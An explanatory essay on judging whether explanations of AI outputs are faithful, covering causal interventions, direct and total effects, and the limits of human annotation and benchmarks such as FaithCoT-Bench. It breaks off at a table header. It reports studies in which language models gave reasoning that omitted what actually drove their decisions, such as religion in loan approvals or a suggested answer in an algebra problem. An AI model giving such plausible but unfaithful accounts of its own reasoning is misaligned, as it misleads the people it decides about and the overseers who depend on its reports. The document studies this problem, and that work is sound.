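# Judging whether explanations of AI outputs are faithful: human annotation, its biases, and causal tests

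## Explanations of model outputs and what makes them faithful

An explanation of a model's output is an account of why the model produced that output rather than another. People want explanations when a machine-learning system, today often a large language model, helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a diagnosis, and researchers have built many methods for producing them. An explanation can be convincing but wrong about the model. Researchers who study faithfulness try to tell when an explanation is right, which is hard because nobody can look up the true answer.

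In an invented example, a company has a language model score CVs from 0 to 100 for a bookkeeping job. Scores below 50 count as "weak" and scores of 50 or more count as "qualified". One applicant, aged 58, has six years of experience after a late change of career and scores 41. The explanation next to the rating is that the applicant lacks experience. A sceptical recruiter edits the CV and has the model score it again.

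| Version of the CV | Age | Years of experience | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58 | 6 | 41 | weak |
| Only experience changed | 58 | 9 | 47 | weak |
| Only age changed | 34 | 6 | 63 | qualified |
| Age changed, experience follows | 34 | 2 | 55 | qualified |

Three more years of experience leave the applicant at "weak", while a lower age with nothing else changed is enough for "qualified". So the explanation points to a minor factor and omits the larger one. (The last row allows for the fact that a 34-year-old would probably have had less time to gain experience.)

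Real models behave similarly. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched seven models from 2025 for factors that shift decisions without appearing as reasons in the models' written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the first application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the second. The average effect was small, with the model approving minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. But where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of responses.

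### Four forms of explanation

A feature attribution scores the importance of each part of the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it as a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ, one for each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. Some methods delete or mask a token and record how the output changes. Gradient methods compute how steeply the output changes with the token's internal representation, and Shapley methods average a token's contribution across different combinations of the other tokens. For the CV, the token "58" might get a large negative score and "six" a small one. A single number per token cannot show that two words matter only together, so some methods score pairs of words or phrases instead.

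A rationale is a subset of the input offered as the reason for the output, such as the phrase "six years as a bookkeeper" marked in yellow. Writers use these terms loosely. Sun groups scores and marked passages together as "highlight explanations", and many authors also call a free-text justification a rationale.

A concept-based explanation states how much a high-level property of the input affects the output. An applicant's age, for example, can show in a birth date, a graduation year or a mention of grandchildren, and the explanation gives one effect for age however the text conveys it. The explanation can be local, about one applicant, or global, about applicants in general. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that this form suits decision-makers and end users because it uses the terms they think in.

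The remaining form is free text, such as the sentence about lacking experience. A model may write this explanation after its answer, or write it first and answer from it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have produced it, but may still correctly describe what did. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, can influence the answer. Researchers introduced it to improve answers rather than to explain them. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even when a model needs the chain to solve a task, the chain may leave out some of what the model used.

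A language model can also imitate the other forms of explanation on request. The self-explanations discussed in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) include a model's own list of important words and its statement of what change to the input would have altered the answer. Such a list looks like a feature attribution, but it may not match scores computed from the model.

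### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definitions are those of Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and evaluators often measure it by how closely the explanation matches the reasons people would give themselves. Some authors write "fidelity" for faithfulness. An explanation can have either property without the other:

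- Faithful and plausible: another applicant has no bookkeeping experience, the explanation is the missing experience, and adding some raises the rating.
- Faithful but not plausible: the explanation is the CV's two-column layout, which strikes everyone as absurd, and a one-column version of the same CV does get a better rating.
- Plausible but not faithful: the explanation is lack of experience, as for the 58-year-old, and age made the difference.
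- Neither: the explanation is a 7 in the applicant's phone number, and changing the digit does nothing.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. They also describe an easy way to produce such explanations, which is to train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing guarantees that its output tracks the model it is supposed to explain. Explanations drawn from a model's internal states can have the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), on a method that puts those states into words, gives the example of a description in which the model is deciding to soften bad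 news, which is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model does, and every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. In the CV case, the explanation "lacks experience" has some basis, since each extra year of experience adds two points to the score, but experience accounts for little of the result.

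Research on summarisation uses "faithful" in an unrelated sense, calling a summary faithful if the source text supports what it states. A summary can meet this definition even if nobody knows why the model picked those sentences, and an explanation can be faithful to a model whose output is false. Here, the word refers only to faithfulness to the model.

### Causes and interventions

The claim that age "made the difference" is causal, and most work on faithfulness relies, explicitly or implicitly, on the interventionist account of what such claims mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that, on this account, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a "surgical" change to X that can affect Y only through X.

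The encyclopedia gives the example of a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so low readings predict storms, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | reading = low) is the probability of a storm given that someone observes a low reading, while P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the probability given that someone sets the reading to low, regardless of the air pressure. In general, do(C = c) means that an intervention sets C to the value c. This disconnects C from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so changing C can change its effects but not its causes.

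Air pressure is a confounder in this example, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so produces a correlation that does not reflect the effect of one on the other. Age is a confounder in the CV table because it affects both experience and the score. Suppose a recruiter compares two real applicants without editing either CV. One is 58, with six years of experience and a score of 41. The other is 34, with two years of experience and a score of 55. The applicant with more experience scores 14 points lower, although each year of experience adds two points.

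A counterfactual is what the input or output would have been if one factor had been different and the background conditions had stayed the same. Toker and colleagues follow Pearl's three steps to work it out. They fix the background conditions of the actual case, set the factor to its new value, and compute what follows. For a CV, the background includes the applicant's motives and the text's narrative style, so the counterfactual is the same applicant's CV at another age rather than a different person's CV. The difference between the model's outputs for the actual and counterfactual CVs is the individual effect, and the average difference over many such pairs estimates the effect in the population.

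It is difficult to change only one thing in a text. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five language models 2,484 résumés in versions with identical work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnicity. The models estimated a higher mean salary for the male version in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82% of the female mean. But the versions also differed in descriptive wording ("technical" for a man, "understanding" for a woman). When the researchers separated the two effects on 300 résumés, the name, honorific and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect, and the wording accounted for the rest. Attributing the whole gap to the name would therefore have substantially overstated its effect. Keita and colleagues also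 note that identical requests can return different outputs, so the recruiter with one edited CV has only weak evidence and would need repeated runs and more CVs to support a conclusion.

### Direct and total effects

"What is the effect of age on the score?" has two correct answers in the table. Experience is a mediator, a factor that lies on the path from the cause to the outcome: age affects experience, and experience affects the score. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, give work experience this role in their audit of AI résumé scoring. (When the question is about the effect of experience, age is a confounder. When it is about the effect of age, experience is a mediator. The roles belong to the question and not to the variables.)

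The total effect is the change in the outcome when the mediators respond as they naturally would. For averages it is

E[score | do(age = 34)] − E[score | do(age = 58)],

where E stands for the average. For the one applicant it is 55 − 41, a gain of 14 points. The direct effect is the change when experience stays where it was at the original age, 63 − 41, a gain of 22. What remains is the indirect effect through experience, 55 − 63, a loss of 8, and the two parts add up to the total. They can pull in opposite directions, as they do here. The stock example in Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis that also prevents pregnancies, which themselves encourage thrombosis.

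Discrimination law is usually concerned with the direct effect. Pearl quotes a 1996 American ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Keeping everything else the same can mean holding the mediator at a level chosen in advance (the controlled direct effect) or at the level it had for this person before the change (the natural direct effect). In the CV example the two effects are equal, because a year of experience is worth two points at any age. They differ for Pearl's patient, who takes aspirin only when under treatment and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. The treatment does nothing if aspirin is held at its pre-treatment level of zero, but it works if aspirin is fixed at some positive dose.

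Whether an explanation of the model counts as correct can depend on the choice between direct and total effect. Suppose the explanation is "age lowers this applicant's score by 22 points". This matches the direct effect exactly but is off by 8 points from the total effect. The model is the same in both cases and only ever receives a text. The two effects differ in how much of that text the evaluator allows to change along with age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes that whether an effect is direct also depends on which factors are listed, because adding another mediator to the list may turn a direct effect into an indirect one.

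### What an evaluation compares an explanation with

Nobody can score an explanation by comparing it directly with the model's own reasoning. With an open model, one can record every arithmetic operation behind the 41, but the record consists of billions of numbers, none of them labeled "age" or "experience". With a proprietary model, outsiders can't get even that record. Jacovi and Goldberg see a more basic problem of definition, since it is unclear what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two of them. The chain of thought can't substitute for the model's reasoning in this comparison, because it is one of the explanations being judged.

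Evaluators therefore need a reference to treat as the correct answer. One option is a causal proxy, where they intervene, measure the effect on the output, and check the explanation against that measurement. The recruiter's edits are a small example, and tests that remove parts of the input work the same way. The other option is human judgement, which evaluations use in three ways.

Annotators for the HateExplain benchmark, described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), highlighted the parts of a text that justified their own decisions, and evaluators can treat those highlights as the ground truth for a model's explanation. In the CV example, annotators would very likely highlight the six years of experience, so the unfaithful explanation would score well.

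People may also rate whether an explanation is clear, coherent or helpful, or try to predict the model's output from it, which tests its simulatability. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality can measure only plausibility.

People can also write the counterfactuals. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and had crowdworkers rewrite them as if one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the noise, had been different and all else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. An evaluator runs a model on a review and its rewritten version, then uses the difference in output as the reference for judging explanations of that model. The crowdworkers decide which words have to change when, for example, the food turns bad, but nobody gives an opinion on why the model produced its output. Toker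 and colleagues call the rewritten texts an "imperfect proxy" because they come from an editor rather than from an intervention on the process that produced the original.

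## The argument that people cannot judge faithfulness

A recruiter who reads that the 58-year-old applicant "lacks experience" can tell whether the explanation sounds right. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the recruiter cannot tell whether it is faithful. They give the reason in half a sentence, "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary", which leaves some steps implicit. Written out, the argument has three premises:

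1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person has to compare it with how the model reached its output.
2. A person who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation.
3. The people who judge explanations do need them.

These people therefore don't know how the model reached its output, so they have to compare the explanation with their own idea of how to score a CV, or of how a machine would probably do it. Their verdict measures how well the explanation agrees with that idea, which is its plausibility.

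Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same reasoning to labels. An annotator who marks the words that made the model give a 41 would have to know which words those were. Annotators therefore can't supply correct faithfulness labels for training or testing an explanation method.

Their guidelines for testing faithfulness rule out three practices:

- Asking people to judge the quality of explanations.
- Relying on gold labels, meaning answers that people have marked as correct. An explanation method has to work on the model's mistakes too, and gold labels reflect what people think the model should do.
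- Inferring faithfulness from how well users perform a task with the help of the explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg want the same tests applied to models whose designers call them "inherently interpretable". Researchers had treated attention weights, which set how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

### A useful heat map that explains nothing

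The rule against judging faithfulness by user performance is the least obvious of these, since an explanation that helps people seems like a good one. Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can help users without being faithful, using a hypothetical system that displays a heat map over the words of its input. The heat map highlights random content words when the system's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.

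As a made-up example, suppose the system answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A user working alone gets 60 right, including 15 of the 30 that the system gets wrong. Suppose also that the heat map highlights sensible words whenever the system is right and commas whenever it is wrong. A user who accepts the system's answer when the highlights look sensible, and ignores it otherwise, gets 70 + 15 = 85 right. That is more than either gets alone, even though the highlights have no connection to how the system reached any of its answers.

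Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the case is extreme but argue that any correlation between how good explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance. Real heat maps might produce a milder version of the effect, for example if they were messier when the model's confidence was low.

### The case against plausibility as a criterion

Jacovi and Goldberg object to passing off plausibility as faithfulness. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, go further and recommend against using plausibility as a criterion for evaluating or optimising explainable AI (XAI) methods. Much of their discussion concerns heat maps over images, where a common plausibility score is the overlap between the region a method highlights and the region people marked.

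Jin and colleagues mainly object that the plausibility score mixes up the model and the explanation method. They compare the method to a telescope, which should show what is there. If a tumour classifier relies on the wrong part of a scan, a faithful method highlights that part and scores badly. Developers can raise the score by training the classifier to use the regions doctors use. This may well improve the classifier, but it doesn't make a fixed explanation method any better at explaining. If developers instead keep the classifier and choose a more plausible method, the explanations become more convincing for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction "misleading". Across 16 methods on a brain-tumour task, they found that methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger share of misleading explanations.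 This partly follows from the definition, since a method that raises plausibility everywhere will also push more explanations of wrong predictions over the threshold for counting as plausible.

The criterion can also reject explanations that people would learn from. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier labels a picture "bee" because of the flowers in it. A heat map over the flowers, with a caption naming them, scores poorly because flowers are a bad reason to label a picture "bee", even though the explanation lets a reader understand what the classifier did.

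Jin and colleagues also prove a result about people who work with a model. In the simplest case, a user accepts the model's answer with probability p and otherwise gives their own, and p is the same whether the model is right or wrong. If the model is right with probability A and the user with probability H, together they are right with probability

pA + (1 − p)H.

This is a weighted average of A and H, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Beating both requires users to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, so explanations have to look better when the model is right. Jacovi and Goldberg's fake heat map meets that condition perfectly. A method can therefore be useful in this sense but unfaithful. Jin and colleagues keep "truthfulness", their word for faithfulness, as a separate minimum requirement.

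Jin and colleagues reanalysed data from 35 neurosurgeons to show that plausible explanations sway people. Each surgeon graded tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone and then with a model's prediction and heat map, and rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The mean rating was 6.45 for the 649 final decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed. Jin and colleagues still found an effect after adjusting for the difficulty of the scans, but they call the evidence indirect. A surgeon who had already reached the model's grade alone would agree with it anyway, and might also like the heat map better.

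Jin and colleagues still accept plausibility as a means to some other ends. Users can catch errors by looking for implausible explanations if these tend to accompany wrong predictions. Researchers can test this by measuring the correlation between plausibility and the correctness of predictions, which was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in Jin and colleagues' earlier work on tumour grading. Plausibility scores can also help test whether explanations reveal a known bias or point to something new. Jin and colleagues do not accept plausibility as a means to understandability, transparency or trustworthiness, and they treat experiments with real users as the gold standard for usefulness.

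### Who the argument excludes

The third premise, that the people who judge explanations need them, is true of the recruiter only until the recruiter has edited the CV and rescored it. The recruiter can then correctly reject "lacks experience" as the main reason, so the argument does not apply to someone in this position. But this verdict rests on the measurements, and anyone else who read the table would reach it too.

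People need to see much of an intervention to judge faithfulness from it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took the reasoning that two models wrote while solving grade-school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. Then they showed 80 people the original reasoning and the start of the changed sentence, and asked which one of four earlier sentences would change the later one if deleted. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody got half of the 50 questions right. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. Seeing the result of a deletion barely helped participants when they weren't told which sentence had been deleted, though telling them would have given away the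 answer.

People who build a model with a known rule are better placed than the recruiter to judge an explanation of it, because they don't need to run a test. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) used a simple model that recognises handwritten digits by adding up weighted pixel values. They changed the weights so that the top-left pixel contributed most to every digit's score. They then knew that a heat map peaking in that corner was faithful, because it displayed the terms the model added up. A common metric, the Pointing Game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box marking the object, where people expect the evidence to be. The explanations' score on this metric fell from 100% to 0%, even though they were faithful and the model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%.

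DFKI, a German AI research centre, makes the same distinction in its catalogue of evaluation methods, where a reference tests fidelity if it follows uniquely from how someone generated the data, and plausibility if it comes from human judgement. However, planting a rule in the data gives less certainty about what a model uses than setting its weights does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that high accuracy on such data doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the intended features. Even complete knowledge of the weights doesn't settle what an explanation should include. Wang and Wang's corner pixel adds the same amount to every digit's score, so it never affects which digit the model chooses. It belongs in an explanation of the score, but arguably not in an explanation of why the model chose 7 over 1.

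A person can also help test an explanation without judging it. In simulatability tests, also called forward simulation, a participant predicts the model's output, and the evaluator compares the prediction with the actual output. Nobody has to know how the model works, so the first premise doesn't apply. Correctly predicting a model's mistake counts as success, which distinguishes these tests from measures of how well users perform their own task. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among existing tests of fidelity, so their guidelines can hardly rule out all human participation.

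Baer and colleagues tested how well such predictions track the correctness of explanations. They showed 200 participants curves that a simulated classifier sorted into two classes according to whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map served as the explanation, and the researchers shifted it to overlap that stretch by a set amount. Because the classifier was simulated, they knew exactly how correct each explanation was.

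| Overlap with the true location | Mean share of outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The predictions give some information about correctness, but it is coarse. The researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more between 70% and 55% overlap, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Many participants stayed near chance even with perfect explanations, so a failure to predict may mean only that an explanation is hard to use.

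The fake heat map shows another weakness of forward simulation. It highlights content words when the system answers a yes-or-no question correctly and commas when it answers incorrectly, so anyone who knows the right answer can predict the output every time without learning how the system reached it. One remedy is to have people predict outputs for changed inputs, since commas highlighted in one question do not help them predict the answer to a different one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a test of this kind, called counterfactual simulatability.

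In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models, rather than people, predicted a model's behaviour with and without its explanations of itself. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These tests are informative because the predictions can be checked against a recorded output, whether a person or a model makes them.

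### A strong and a weak conclusion

People draw either a strong or a weak conclusion from this argument. The strong one is that human judgement carries no information about faithfulness. The weak one is that unaided human judgement can't validate an explanation as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's wording is closer to the strong conclusion, since they write that human judgement measures plausibility and should therefore play no part in evaluating faithfulness. Some later summaries are milder. For example, *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) credits them with the view that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgement, which makes human judgement unnecessary but doesn't rule it out.

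The premises support only the weak conclusion. People who can't observe how a model works may still guess right more often than not, particularly if the model learned from human decisions and picked up human reasons along the way. Bayes' rule shows how much their approval is worth:

odds(faithful, given approval) = odds(faithful) × P(approval | faithful) / P(approval | unfaithful).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Above 1, approval is evidence for faithfulness, and below 1, it is evidence against. In this invented example, the same raters judge explanations of two CV-scoring models:

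| What the model relies on | Faithful explanations approved | Unfaithful explanations approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and qualifications | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Page layout | 10% | 40% | 1/4 |

The strong conclusion requires a ratio of 1 for every model, which there is no reason to expect, but the weak one requires only that raters don't know which row applies. To find out, someone has to determine by other means which explanations are faithful, and the ratings then add little. Wang and Wang describe a similar pattern, in which a plausibility metric gives faithful explanations high scores when the model works as people expect and low scores when it doesn't.

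Levy and colleagues' results may be an example of this. Participants scored 37.8% on reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1, clearly better than guessing, and 20.9% on reasoning by Qwen3, worse than guessing. But there were only about 25 questions for each model, so the difference could come from the particular questions. The ratio also depends on the rater. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that technical terms may convince a lay reader where a doctor would spot flawed reasoning. Raters also have biases that experiments can measure.

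Jin and colleagues argue that, for a fixed explanation, plausibility depends on people and truthfulness depends on the model, so the two are independent. This does not establish the strong conclusion, because an evaluation compares many explanations. Plausibility and truthfulness can be independent for each explanation and still be correlated across explanations, and that correlation would make people's ratings informative.

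### Explanations are for people

Some researchers object that this argument misses what explanations are for. An explanation is addressed to somebody, so an evaluation that leaves people out can't establish whether it explains anything to them. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which deals with explanations for spotting fake reviews, describes accounts that judge an explanation by the meaning its reader takes from it. Explanations that correspond to the model's internals can strike users as opaque or arbitrary. The paper treats the causal story of the system and the work in which people have to judge, justify and act as two incommensurable standards. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes a stronger claim, concluding that formal fidelity aims at the wrong kind of comprehension. Its users wanted concrete examples linked to their care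 work and never expressed a wish to understand the algorithm. But one of the experts it interviewed warned that in critical medical applications a false explanation could be "more fatal".

This view is a defense of usefulness, including whether people can understand an explanation and act on it. Plausibility also has a modest role. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps plausibility as a goal because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. This does not imply that users can tell whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that usefulness is worth evaluating for some purposes, though they later called the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020).

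People are also needed to choose among faithful explanations. *XALIGN* (2026) cites the finding that human explanations are selective and contrastive, meaning that they pick out a few causes and explain why one thing happened rather than another. An accurate list of everything that influenced a score would not serve most readers well, and only readers can show which parts they need.

But usefulness often depends on faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues want evaluation to focus on whether people can act on explanations, but they say this complements faithfulness rather than replacing it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The 58-year-old applicant may not care how the model works, but if they believe the explanation and spend three years gaining experience, the model will still rate them "weak".

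## Human annotations used as the correct answer

Evaluators who want a human reference usually have annotators record their own reasons once, then compare every later explanation with that record. This is cheaper than having people rate each explanation, and the same record can serve as the correct answer for years, even for models built later.

### Marked words and overlap scores

In an early example, *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added human explanations to about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task for each pair is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). According to *NILE* (2020), crowdworkers highlighted words that could explain the correct label and then used those words to write an explanation. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that the wording of these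 explanations varies too much for them to serve as a reference for reliable automatic scoring, so researchers compare 50 to 100 of them with a system's explanations by hand.

Highlighted words are easier to score. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines the e-SNLI highlights with human-marked rationales from six other datasets, including film reviews, fact-checking and reports of medical trials. In some of these, annotators had marked only enough evidence to support the answer, so DeYoung and colleagues had people mark all the evidence in part of the data. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement between annotators and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where they measured it.

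One common score is intersection over union (IOU), the number of words that the human and the explanation both marked, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. ERASER counts an IOU above 0.5 as a match. Another is the token F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the explanation's words that the human also marked, and recall is the share of the human's words that the explanation contains.

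Suppose the CV of the 58-year-old applicant contains the line "aged 58, with six years of experience as a bookkeeper", and an annotator marks "six years of experience". Two explanations of the model's score of 41 would then do as follows:

| Words in the explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | IOU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "years of experience as a bookkeeper" | 3/6 | 3/4 | 0.60 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| "58" | 0/1 | 0/4 | 0 | 0 |

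The explanation about experience narrowly misses the threshold for a match but gets a respectable F1. The explanation "58" gets zero on both scores, although the recruiter's edits showed that age mattered more than experience.

The same thing happens whenever a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that helps predict the answer but that people would not accept as a reason for it. A faithful explanation shows the shortcut and gets a lower score, as in Jin and colleagues' example of the tumour classifier. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with human rationales measures plausibility and doesn't establish what the model relied on, and they add separate tests that remove parts of the input.

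The rules for annotators can also make a faithful explanation look wrong. In e-SNLI, crowdworkers could highlight only words in the hypothesis when the correct label was "neutral". If a model answers "neutral" because of a word in the premise, a faithful explanation will include that word and so won't fully match the reference annotation.

### Annotators and their instructions

People mark different words depending on the instructions they get. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, had crowdworkers mark the important words in 100 film reviews under seven sets of instructions. The crowdworkers marked 21% of the words on average when the instructions defined an important word as one whose removal would lower the reader's confidence in the answer, and 45% when the instructions came with examples of whole marked phrases.

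Chiang and Lee then compared five feature-attribution methods with each set of annotations. The model and the importance scores stayed the same, except that the number of top-scoring words that counted as "marked" followed the average length of the human annotations. These were the kappa values for three of the methods:

| Instructions to annotators | Integrated Gradient | Gradient | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
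| Mark words whose removal would lower confidence | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Follow examples that mark whole phrases | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Integrated Gradient ranks first of five methods under one set of instructions but below Gradient under the other. Some of this could be chance, since there were only 100 reviews, and the results looked different on a second dataset of common-sense questions. But an evaluator who didn't know the instructions couldn't tell why one method had won.

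Occlusion masks one word at a time, which is close to what people given the removal instructions were asked to imagine. But it agreed less with their annotations than the gradient methods did, perhaps because people were predicting the effect on their own confidence, while Occlusion measured the effect on the model.

Careless annotation adds noise. On the common-sense questions, about 17% of the annotations from workers with approval rates above 80% marked no words, although the instructions said such annotations would be rejected. The figure was only 1.7% for workers with approval rates above 95%, but Chiang and Lee still found that some of them marked words at random or marked just the first word.

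Careful annotators also disagree, and some of the disagreement is between social groups. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected rationales for sentiment analysis and common-sense reasoning from six groups of annotators, balanced by age and ethnicity. The rationales differed systematically between groups, and those of 16 language models aligned best with those of older and/or white annotators. A model's score for having the "right reasons" therefore depends partly on whom the researchers recruited. Northeastern University's *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* warns against using human explanations blindly as ground truth and proposes judging them by whether they help a model perform the task. Helpfulness is a sensible standard for training material, but a helpful explanation isn't necessarily a better record of what a model did.

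People's stated reasons may not match their own judgements either. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, examined 400 gradings by ten tutors, who had scored 100 school essays on ten criteria and marked passages as evidence. The researchers used their own formula to rebuild each score from the criteria and passages. Removing a central criterion, such as description, lowered the rebuilt score by about a quarter on average, while removing cited passages barely changed it. The researchers suggest that tutors may have picked the passages to justify judgements they had already made.

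This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the formula produces much of the contrast. It gives every passage cited under a criterion the same value, the share of marks awarded for that criterion, and then averages these values, so deleting one of several passages can't change the result. The number of passages cited also explained only 16% of the variation in total scores, but tutors can cite a passage as a weakness, so the count needn't rise with the mark even if every citation is sincere. Talsania and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the structure of the explanations and not the causes of the grades. A causal study would have to change a cited passage and have the tutor grade the essay again, as the recruiter did with the CV and the model.

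### Expert labels for chains of thought

Annotators judging a chain of thought have to decide whether the entire text describes how the model reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides expert labels for this. It uses 378 questions from four domains: logic, algebra, biomedicine, and factual questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them and produced over 1,000 usable chains. Two experts in language-model reasoning then labelled each chain as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain.

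According to the instruction sheet, the experts read the question, the chain and the final answer. They ran no tests on the model. A chain with mistakes could still count as faithful if it truthfully represented the model's reasoning. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe this reasoning, so they rely on visible signs of post-hoc reasoning, in which the model settles on an answer and then builds a justification, and of spurious chains, whose steps do not really connect with the question or the answer. The most common signs were skipped steps (24%) and a one-sided case for the chosen option (20%).

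One of the chains concerns what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model writes that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep", infers that it never stood for a phrase, and picks the correct option. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without an explanation. Even if that description of the text is accurate, it doesn't show whether the model used the Greek origin to choose its answer.

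An explanation can also be unfaithful without showing any sign of it in the text. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama answered E to an algebra problem. When the prompt suggested B, the model answered B and gave a coherent derivation that never mentions the suggestion. A reader who sees only the question, the derivation and the answer has no reason to object.

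### Agreement after discussion

The experts labelled the chains in three rounds. They first worked independently. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or had little confidence, refining their list of signs as they went. Finally, they checked each other's labels against the refined list until they agreed, and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Shen and colleagues report a final kappa between 81.0 and 97.2 out of 100, depending on the domain, and cite it as evidence that the labels are trustworthy.

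Kappa is calculated as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. As a made-up example, suppose two annotators each label 35 of 100 chains unfaithful and agree on 70 chains overall. By chance they would agree on 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5% of them, so κ = (0.70 − 0.545) / 0.455 = 0.34, which is poor. They then talk through the 30 disputed chains, settle 25 and discard 5. Kappa rises to 1, although neither of them has learned anything new about the model.

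A high kappa after discussion shows that two people can apply a shared standard consistently, but not that their labels are valid, because the standard itself may be wrong. If two recruiters agreed to call every explanation that mentions experience "faithful", their kappa would be perfect, and they would both be wrong about the 58-year-old. Discarding unresolved cases also leaves a benchmark with fewer of the chains that are hard to classify under the standard.

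Agreement between annotators is stronger evidence that their labels are correct when they can see what they are judging. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people check whether each step of a chain of thought follows from a passage given to the model. Pairs of annotators labelled the steps independently and reached a kappa of 0.82, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. This is about the same as the lowest figure in FaithCoT-Bench, but the *GRACE* annotators could look up the answer in the passage. Pham and colleagues call following from the passage "context faithfulness", which is close to what "faithful" means in research on summarisation. They distinguish it from "process faithfulness", which is faithfulness to the model.

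### Wrong answers and unfaithful labels

The labels in FaithCoT-Bench are related to whether the answer was correct:

| Final answer | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
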